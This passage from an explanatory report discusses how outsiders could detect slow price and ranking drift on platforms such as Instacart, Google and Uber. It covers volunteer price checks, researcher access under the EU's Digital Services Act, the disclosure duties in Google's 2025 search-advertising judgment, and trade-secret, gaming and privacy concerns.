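To detect drift, volunteers would have to check the price of the same basket every month and compare it with a price Instacart does not control. The shelf price in the physical store would be a good choice, because wholesale costs and inflation affect it too. If the ratio between the app's price and the shelf price normally varies by 2%, volunteers who knew its usual value would need about 12 monthly checks to detect a rise of 0.3% a month. They would also have to replace products that the store no longer sold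 and keep enough people involved for a year. Without a check from before the rise began, they might mistake the raised prices for normal ones.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers before companies answered its requests. Binns and colleagues therefore also recommend transparency through regulation, and for large platforms they point to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

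Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets qualifying researchers collect public data from the platform, such as posts and their share counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data, which could include records of what a recommender showed to users. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or children. Research on a slow shift towards angrier posts would probably qualify, but a study of slowly rising advertisement prices fits less easily.

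A platform's internal data could give outsiders the best evidence of drift in a feed. With three years of monthly figures for each type of post, and the dates of ranking changes, a researcher could see a trend and check whether it followed those changes or events in the news. But vetted access only became available on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, so there has been little time for long studies. Platforms also cannot provide records they have deleted.

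Researchers have had trouble getting even public data. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for researchers too burdensome. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. Such obstacles especially harm research on slow change, because a researcher who loses access for a year cannot later collect posts that users have since deleted.

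The act also requires these companies to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including risks from their recommenders, and to publish reports on the results. The first reports came out in late 2024. Yearly reports would be a good way to find drift if each company repeated the same measurements and compared them with those from its first report, but the act does not require this. A company can choose new measures each year, describe a risk in words, or compare results only with the previous year's, which is a rolling baseline. Companies must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, so early records could be gone before a slow change becomes large. Google's advertising prices, for example, took about eight years to double.

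Unlike researchers, regulators can require a company to explain how it designs and tests its recommenders, so they could ask what its internal holdouts found. This works only if the company ran a holdout and someone at the regulator knows to ask.

### What Google must disclose about its auction

A court can order a company to report changes that outsiders cannot observe. In September 2025, Judge Mehta ruled that Google must disclose material changes to its advertising auction. The two sides could not agree on how to carry out his decisions, so he settled the wording in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), signed on 5 December.

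The judgment requires Google to report periodically to the governments that sued it and to a new Technical Committee of five experts. For each reportable change to the auction for search text advertisements, Google must either supply its public announcement or explain why none is necessary. Advertisers receive only the public announcements. The governments can challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate.

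The judgment leaves it to the governments to propose which changes are large enough to report. They must submit the proposal to the court, after hearing the committee's views, within "a reasonable period" of the committee's appointment. The proposal must also set the frequency of the reports, limit the burden on Google and keep its trade secrets out of public announcements.

The definition of a reportable change will largely determine whether the reports can reveal slow drift. Suppose Google had to report only changes that raised the average cost per click by 1% or more. Twenty changes of 0.9% each would go unreported but together raise prices by almost 20%. A rule that also covered the cumulative effect of all changes since a fixed date would catch them. The definition must also specify whether side effects count, because a new page design or looser keyword matching can raise prices without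 any change to the auction formula.

Google has to report changes that result from experiments on part of its traffic, but not the experiments themselves. It could therefore repeat a price test like Gamma Yellow without reporting it.

The committee's other powers may be more useful for finding drift. Its members can interview Google's staff, inspect documents, and study and run the source code, as long as they keep what they learn confidential. If Google has kept old versions of the auction, the members could run the same bids through the old and new versions and measure how much changes to the formula alone had raised prices, but the judgment does not explicitly require Google to keep old versions. Advertisers cannot do the calculation themselves, because the court declined to make Google give them detailed data on individual searches.

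Google (2025) argued in a brief that unlimited compliance reports, interviews and document requests would be unreasonable. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia largely kept these broad powers, but let Google object in court to the committee's recommendations. The parties assured him that they would bring him only their most important disputes, but he wrote in his opinion that he was "skeptical".

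In November 2026, the committee advised the court that AI companies could safely receive Google's search results (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The reporting duties run for six years from February 2026 unless the appeals court overturns them. Google filed its final brief on 19 October 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

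Even if the judgment stands, the reports will begin after prices had already doubled. They may show whether prices drift further, but not how much of the earlier rise Google caused.

### Trade secrets, gaming and privacy

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. A ranking or auction formula may be valuable to competitors, which is why the Google judgment binds the committee to confidentiality. The Digital Services Act lets a platform ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, but the platform must propose another way to provide the data. Outsiders looking for drift need results more than formulas. Telling advertisers that a change made the same clicks 1.5% more expensive would help them considerably but would do little to help a rival build an auction.

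Publishing exact weights or the rules of a spam filter can also help people manipulate a system. Secrecy is only a partial defence, since publishers on Facebook learned to provoke arguments by watching their own audience figures. A company can reduce the risk by reporting averages or by waiting a few months before it publishes details. A three-month delay matters much less for slow drift than for a sudden fault.

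Companies can also game the checks. A company that knew which accounts or products investigators were watching could hold those prices steady while raising others, and one that knew the reporting threshold could split a large change into smaller ones. Volunteers with ordinary accounts are harder to single out, and investigators can keep some of the products they track secret.

The privacy objection is strongest when researchers want detailed records about individuals. Uber's files contained years of drivers' movements and earnings. Binns and colleagues had the drivers' permission, processed the original files on a dedicated laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office, and removed names and other identifying details before using the data elsewhere. These precautions took time and money that many research groups do not have. But much of the evidence for drift does not require individual records.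 Each month, Uber could publish its share of all fares in a city and its share of the most expensive tenth without revealing anything about a particular driver or passenger.
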